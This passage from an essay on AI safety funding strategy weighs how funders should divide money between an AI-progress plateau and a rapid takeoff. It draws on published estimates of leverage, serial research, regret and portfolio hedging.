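A funder who sees a plateau begin could start much of the plateau research then, whereas the model so far assumes that all the work has to be done now. If only 30% of the plateau research would lose its value if delayed, only that part needs funding now. The plateau's weight then falls from 0.2 to 0.06, and with logarithmic returns its share of the portfolio falls from 20% to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.8), or about 7%. With a 40% chance of a plateau, the share falls from 40% to 17%.

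Some takeoff work can wait too. *Which questions can't we punt* argues that AI strategy researchers should postpone many questions about the later stages of the transition, such as how to govern space or align superintelligence. AI will eventually multiply the capacity for such research a hundredfold, in about five years by the essay's guess, with a range of 1.5 to 15. So work done today on questions that can wait until then may be worth very little.

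A commenter on the essay calculates that, with logarithmic returns, a topic with a 50% chance that later AI work will make today's work obsolete should get half as much effort as an equally important topic without that risk. At a 90% chance, it should get a tenth as much.

The plateau gets more than 7% if deferral is applied to both sides. If half of the takeoff work has a 90% chance of becoming obsolete in this way, the weight of that half falls from 0.4 to 0.04, while the urgent half keeps its 0.4. The plateau's weight of 0.06 is then 12% of the total.

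The commenter doubts that many questions have more than a 90% chance of getting AI help in time. Outsiders may not have access to the best AI, people may need an answer early to get used to it, and AI may become good at engineering long before philosophy. Someone replied that some questions can be left for later more safely than the commenter suggests. For example, people before the industrial revolution could have predicted that humanity would have far more capacity to think about space by the time anyone reached the moon. Today's models do much better at work that software can check than at judging research, which supports the commenter's caution.

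Plateau research can wait for evidence of which scenario is happening, but it shouldn't wait for better AI to do it, because in a plateau the hundredfold increase might not come at all.

### Projects that help in both scenarios

At the best split, another $1 million has the same expected value, V, whether it goes to specialised plateau work or specialised takeoff work. V already accounts for the probability of each scenario. If a $1 million project would do a fraction a as much good as the plateau work in a plateau, and a fraction b as much good as the takeoff work in a takeoff, its expected value is (a + b)V. It therefore beats both kinds of specialised work if a + b is greater than 1.

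A project that is 60% as good as the specialists' work in each scenario has a total of 1.2, so it is the better choice. The rule doesn't include the probability of a plateau because the split already reflects it.

The figures below are rough judgements that illustrate the rule for four lines of research:

| Research | Effectiveness in a plateau | Effectiveness in a takeoff | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
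| Monitoring AI agents | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 |
| Interpretability | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.1 |
| AI agents that repair software flaws | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Agent foundations | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

**Monitoring** is useful in both a plateau and a takeoff because companies need it whenever they run many agents. In a takeoff, it would be most useful early on, while AI is speeding up AI research but people can still understand much of what the AI does.

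**Interpretability** passes narrowly, and its score depends on how AI changes. ozziegooen expects in *ozziegooen's Shortform* that current interpretability and evaluation work will be "pretty useless" if AI is built very differently in ten years. Lowering interpretability's takeoff score to 0.2 would reduce its total to 0.8. A takeoff in 2027 would probably start from models much like today's, so interpretability is a safer investment for that case than for a takeoff after a long plateau.

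**Repairing software** falls just short at equal cost. If a team could do the same work for four fifths of the money, the total would rise to about 1.1, which is enough to change the answer.

**Agent foundations** fails unless unfinished theory is worth a lot in a takeoff. Nesov (2025), in *Short Timelines Don't Devalue Long Horizon Research*, argues that it is, because even hopelessly incomplete research helps people direct future AI researchers and rely less on AI's own judgment about what to study. One commenter thinks short timelines still make such research about ten times less useful, because it takes time away from work on current systems or policy. Another warns that AI companies may not give their computing power to theories their leaders don't respect. Given the scores above, agent foundations would need a takeoff score of 0.7 instead of 0.3 to break even, which seems a lot to expect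 of unfinished work.

The rule only works near the best split. With logarithmic returns, if plateau work should get 20% of all spending but gets 5%, another dollar of specialised plateau work is worth 0.2/0.05, or 4, compared with 0.84 for takeoff work. Monitoring would be worth 0.8 × 4 + 0.6 × 0.84, or about 3.7, so the specialised plateau work should come first.

### The dispute over leverage

Leverage is the hardest part of the model to estimate. Will MacAskill and Mia Taylor try to estimate it in Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) by comparing worlds in which AI research becomes fully automated by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. They do not assume a plateau, but an eight-year stall followed by a takeoff would resemble their 2035 case.

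They distinguish two ways to improve the long-term future. One is to reduce the risk that AI takes over. Its value is the reduction in risk multiplied by how good the future would be without a takeover. The other is to make a future without a takeover better, for instance by preventing coups. Its value is the improvement multiplied by the chance that AI wouldn't take over anyway.

To estimate how good the future would be without a takeover, each of them multiplied four probabilities for each date: that no group of fewer than 20 people ends up with nearly all the world's resources, that no other catastrophe ruins the future, that enough of the people in power have good values, and that those people don't go wrong in developing their values or compromising with others.

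| AI research fully automated by | Value of the future, Taylor | Value of the future, MacAskill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 0.21 | 0.044 |
| 2035 | 0.27 | 0.068 |
| 2045 | 0.14 | 0.043 |

By these figures, preventing a takeover is worth 29% to 54% more in the 2035 case than in the 2027 case. Someone who could cut the risk by one percentage point in the 2035 case should therefore focus on 2027 only if they could cut it by roughly 1.3 to 1.5 points in that case. MacAskill and Taylor think experienced researchers who can start immediately could probably do this. They doubt that funders could, because new projects can't absorb tens of billions of dollars in a year or two.

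They conclude that work against takeover has the most leverage if AI research becomes fully automated in 2 to 10 years. Within that range, direct work does better if automation comes sooner, and funding does better if it comes later. Work on the quality of the future has the most leverage if automation takes more than 10 years, mainly because a takeover is then less likely to make that work irrelevant, but also because more resources would be available by then. The effective altruism community, whose members try to do the most good with their money and careers, has grown by 10% to 25% a year. At that rate it would be two to six times as large after eight years.

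The estimates are fragile. MacAskill and Taylor call many of the inputs guesses and say they could easily have reached a different order on another day. The low value for 2045 depends heavily on their view that China is more likely to lead by then and that power would be more concentrated if it did. Taylor's four probabilities for 2045 also multiply to 0.16, not 0.14, which lowers the advantage of 2035 over 2045 from 93% to about 75%. Their more useful point is that preventing a disaster is worth more if the world that survives is a good one.

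The newsletter Multiplier reaches a result that favours early AI much more strongly. It begins with Ryan Greenblatt's estimates of when people will make the most important decisions about AI. Many of these come years after AI research is automated. It then multiplies each period's importance by a guess at leverage:

| Period | Share of important decisions | Leverage | Share of effort |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
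| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029 to 2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033 to 2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | 1/3 | 13% |

This applies the logarithmic rule to four periods. With square-root returns, the share before 2029 would be 63%. The leverage figures come from a 2024 internal survey that asked a slightly different question, and Multiplier says they may be totally wrong.

The two sets of figures are compatible, because Multiplier estimates how much difference an effort makes, while Forethought's value figures describe how much that difference is worth. If an effort reduces risk three times as much before 2029, but success is worth up to 54% more in 2035, early work is still about twice as valuable. The disagreement is over who can achieve that threefold difference in risk reduction.

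Toby Ord argues in his Forethought essay for planning over the whole range of dates when advanced AI might arrive, instead of picking the most likely one. He agrees that people should give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, since the world is least prepared for it, and he thinks governments give it far too little. But he suspects that people who already work on AI safety have gone beyond hedging and are betting on early arrival. If advanced AI takes until 2035, different companies may lead, and plans tailored to today's companies and politicians may be useless.

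Greenblatt accepts that the dates are uncertain but argues, in reply to the Forethought essay, that most people should still focus on short timelines. When he wrote, he put the chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years at 50%. He thinks early scenarios are more neglected and more dangerous, and easier to plan for because less will have changed. He also argues that work aimed at them tends to stay useful if AI takes longer, whereas work aimed at later scenarios is less useful if AI comes soon. Others add that if AI takes longer, there will be time then to work on later scenarios.

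Greenblatt's argument about transfer is strong for misalignment, because a method for monitoring next year's agents will probably help with agents of the same ability five years later. It is much weaker for gradual disempowerment, because containing a powerful new model doesn't help anyone find out whether a benefits office can still decide cases without AI. Greenblatt says the objection he finds most sympathetic is that much of the work should aim at a better future, and that such work has more leverage if AI takes longer. He currently disagrees with both parts but is very unsure.

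### Work that nobody can hurry

Serial work cannot wait, even if its results are only needed later, because its steps take years in sequence and more money or staff cannot speed them up. For example, to learn whether relying on AI every day weakens people's judgment over eight years, researchers have to follow them for eight years.

If a plateau has a 10% chance of ending each year, an eight-year study that starts when the plateau begins has a 43% chance of finishing before the plateau ends. If the funder waits three years to confirm the plateau, the chance falls to 31%, and even a tenfold budget increase in year three would not make up for the delay.

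Ord gives examples from his own career. In 2009 he and MacAskill founded Giving What We Can, and more than 10,000 people have since joined by pledging part of their income to charity. Ten years ago he didn't know what a colleague meant by "AI governance", and now hundreds of people work in that field. He once thought it was too late to write another book, because a book takes about five years to have an effect. But he put the chance of transformative AI within five years at one in five, so a book would keep 80% of its expected value.

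That calculation depends on the forecast. At a 50% chance the book would keep half its value, and at 80% it would keep a fifth. A book worth three times as much as the author's next best project would be worth writing in the first case but not in the second. Ord also admits that work on AI safety is more neglected now than it will be later, and that this can matter more than the risk of finishing too late. He guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it remains their best option about half the time once they allow for AI.

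The case for postponing strategy questions is compatible with such work. One commenter on *Which questions can't we punt* points out that preparations such as biological monitoring need more than thought and may have unavoidable delays. The essay recommends doing a little low-effort work even on questions that can wait, in case the expected AI help doesn't arrive.

For serial work, that usually means paying for the first stage. A funder could spend $500,000 now on testing how well caseworkers decide without AI, and commit the other $10 million for follow-up tests only if AI progress slows. Researchers would then already have their baseline if progress slows, and the funder would lose about 5% of the cost of the full study if it doesn't.

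### How the answer depends on who is deciding

A large funder can divide its own money roughly according to the model, but a small donor should consider how the whole field's money is divided. Suppose the field spends $10 million on plateau work and $490 million on takeoff work when the right split is 20/80. With logarithmic returns, another dollar for plateau work then does about twelve times as much good as another dollar for takeoff work. Someone with $1 million should give all of it to plateau work, because copying the 20/80 split would send $800,000 to takeoff work, where it would do far less good.

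Nobody seems to know how the field divides its effort, and Delaney, in *What timelines to act on*, suggests finding out. Ord suspects that long projects get too little, while Multiplier leaves open whether the field is far from the leverage-weighted split it proposes. A rough count of grants and staff by when their work is expected to produce results would be easy to make and could settle much of the disagreement.

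Unlike outsiders, a safety team inside a leading AI company has access to models before release. That access is most valuable if the company's next few models matter a great deal. MacAskill and Taylor also expect people in AI safety to have less influence if governments or Chinese companies take the lead. Such a team should therefore spend most of its time preparing for takeoff, and choose projects like monitoring that would also help in a plateau. It can still prepare for a plateau with little effort, for instance by keeping old models and test records so researchers can compare them years later.

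New researchers have fewer immediate opportunities and more years ahead of them. Delaney recommends that secondary school students focus more on long timelines and that people at leading AI companies or in key government jobs focus more on very short ones, even if they all agree on the probabilities.

In Multiplier's example, someone is considering a two-year master's degree in public policy that starts in January 2027. It would make them 40% more effective from 2029 to 2036 but keep them out of work until then. If each period is weighted by its share of important decisions, starting work now scores 15 + 25 + 20 = 60 and taking the degree scores 1.4 × (25 + 20) = 63. If the weights also include leverage, starting work now scores 87 and taking the degree scores 61.

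Starting now scores higher even if the difference in leverage is much smaller than the threefold one that Multiplier assumes. If work before 2029 has k times the leverage of work from 2029 to 2036, starting now scores 15k + 45, which exceeds 63 when k is above 1.2. But this result doesn't apply to a student who can't get a useful job without the degree, because the example assumes that the alternative is an entry-level policy job.

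### Why minimising regret can mislead

People who can't agree on probabilities sometimes look for the plan they would regret least. Formally, they compare each split with the best plan for each scenario and choose the split whose largest shortfall is smallest. If the two scenarios have equal leverage, the best split by this standard is always half on each, because the method doesn't use probabilities.

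With square-root returns and a 20% chance of a plateau, splitting the money in half gives up 14% of the expected benefit of the best split. At a 5% chance, it gives up 26%. An even split protects against a large shortfall in an unlikely scenario by accepting a smaller one in a likely scenario. That may suit someone who has no idea how likely a plateau is, but few funders are in that position.

Informal regret is even less reliable, because people notice some kinds of failure more than others. A researcher will remember a five-year project that became obsolete in year three, but not one they never started that would have had time to succeed. Someone trying to avoid regret over obsolete work will choose short projects too often. An organisation that fears looking alarmist may make the opposite mistake and prepare too little for a takeoff.

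Uncertainty about when powerful AI will arrive can also become an excuse to plan around a convenient date. Ord compares a minister who does this to a mayor who hears that a nearby volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. A sensible mayor would prepare an evacuation plan now and start on any defences that take longer to build.

### When to change the split

A funder should set review dates in advance, perhaps every six months, and write down what evidence would move the money. Otherwise it will be tempting to react to every impressive model or disappointing launch. Some kinds of work are much cheaper to redirect than others:

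| Kind of work | What it costs to change course |
| --- | --- |
| Tests and monitoring tools | Weeks or months of adaptation, with most skills still useful |
| Grants already promised | Damaged trust, or a wait until the grants end |
| Theory | Little to pause, but a lot to restart if the few specialists leave |
| Training new researchers | Several years, and people who may not come back |
| Long studies of people | A gap in the records that nobody can fill |

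For a team that costs $2 million a year, six months of retraining costs about $1 million. If the team's new work would be 25% more valuable than its old work, the gain is worth $500,000 a year and covers the retraining cost after two years. Switching makes sense if the funder expects the new priority to last five years, but not if the funder is likely to reverse it at the next review.

A funder's estimate of the chance of a plateau can change faster than the funder can move its money. If the estimate rose from 20% to 67% after six flat months, and almost no plateau work could wait any longer, the logarithmic share of the budget for plateau work would rise from about 7% to 67%. A foundation that makes three-year grants and renews a third of them each year would need almost two years to move that much money without breaking commitments. Keeping a fifth of the budget uncommitted would let it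 start at once. It should make the most easily reversed changes first, because there would still be a one-in-three chance that no plateau had begun.

A plateau could also shrink the budget just when plateau work needs the most money. Many donors to AI safety owe their wealth to AI companies, whose shares could crash if progress stops. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, lost more than half its market value at one point in 2022. A foundation with $100 million, 80% of it in AI shares, would have $52 million left if those shares fell by 60%.

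One argument for holding AI shares anyway is that if AI advances quickly, they should rise just as alignment work becomes urgent. In *Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress*, Dickens (2022) found that a simple portfolio of this kind would have a correlation of at most 0.3 with AI progress. Under most of his assumptions, donors would do better with an ordinary diversified portfolio that uses some borrowed money, partly because AI then had little effect on the share prices of companies like Google. It has much more effect now, so the correlation is probably higher than he estimated.

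A hedge against takeoff, even a perfect one, would be the wrong place for money meant for a plateau. A funder could keep that money in cash or government bonds, with enough to pay for several years of long studies and key staff. The funder would miss some gains if AI shares kept rising, but those gains would be hard to spend well in a fast takeoff, when experienced people would be in short supply and money would not.

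Losing credibility could do as much damage as losing money. Ord warns that if a date associated with transformative AI passes without incident, the public may write off everyone who mentioned it. He expects some of this with "AI 2027", which was meant as an illustration but which many news outlets reported as a firm prediction. A plateau would make this more likely, and AI shares might crash at the same time. Safety groups would then have to ask sceptical governments to replace the money their donors had lost.

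Groups can reduce this risk by forecasting a range of years instead of a single year and by saying in advance what they would do if progress slowed. They can also point to problems that already exist, so that their proposals don't rest entirely on superintelligence arriving by a certain date. A proposal to stop agents from breaking into health insurance portals would still make sense to a minister in 2031, even if superintelligence had been predicted for 2028 and had not arrived.
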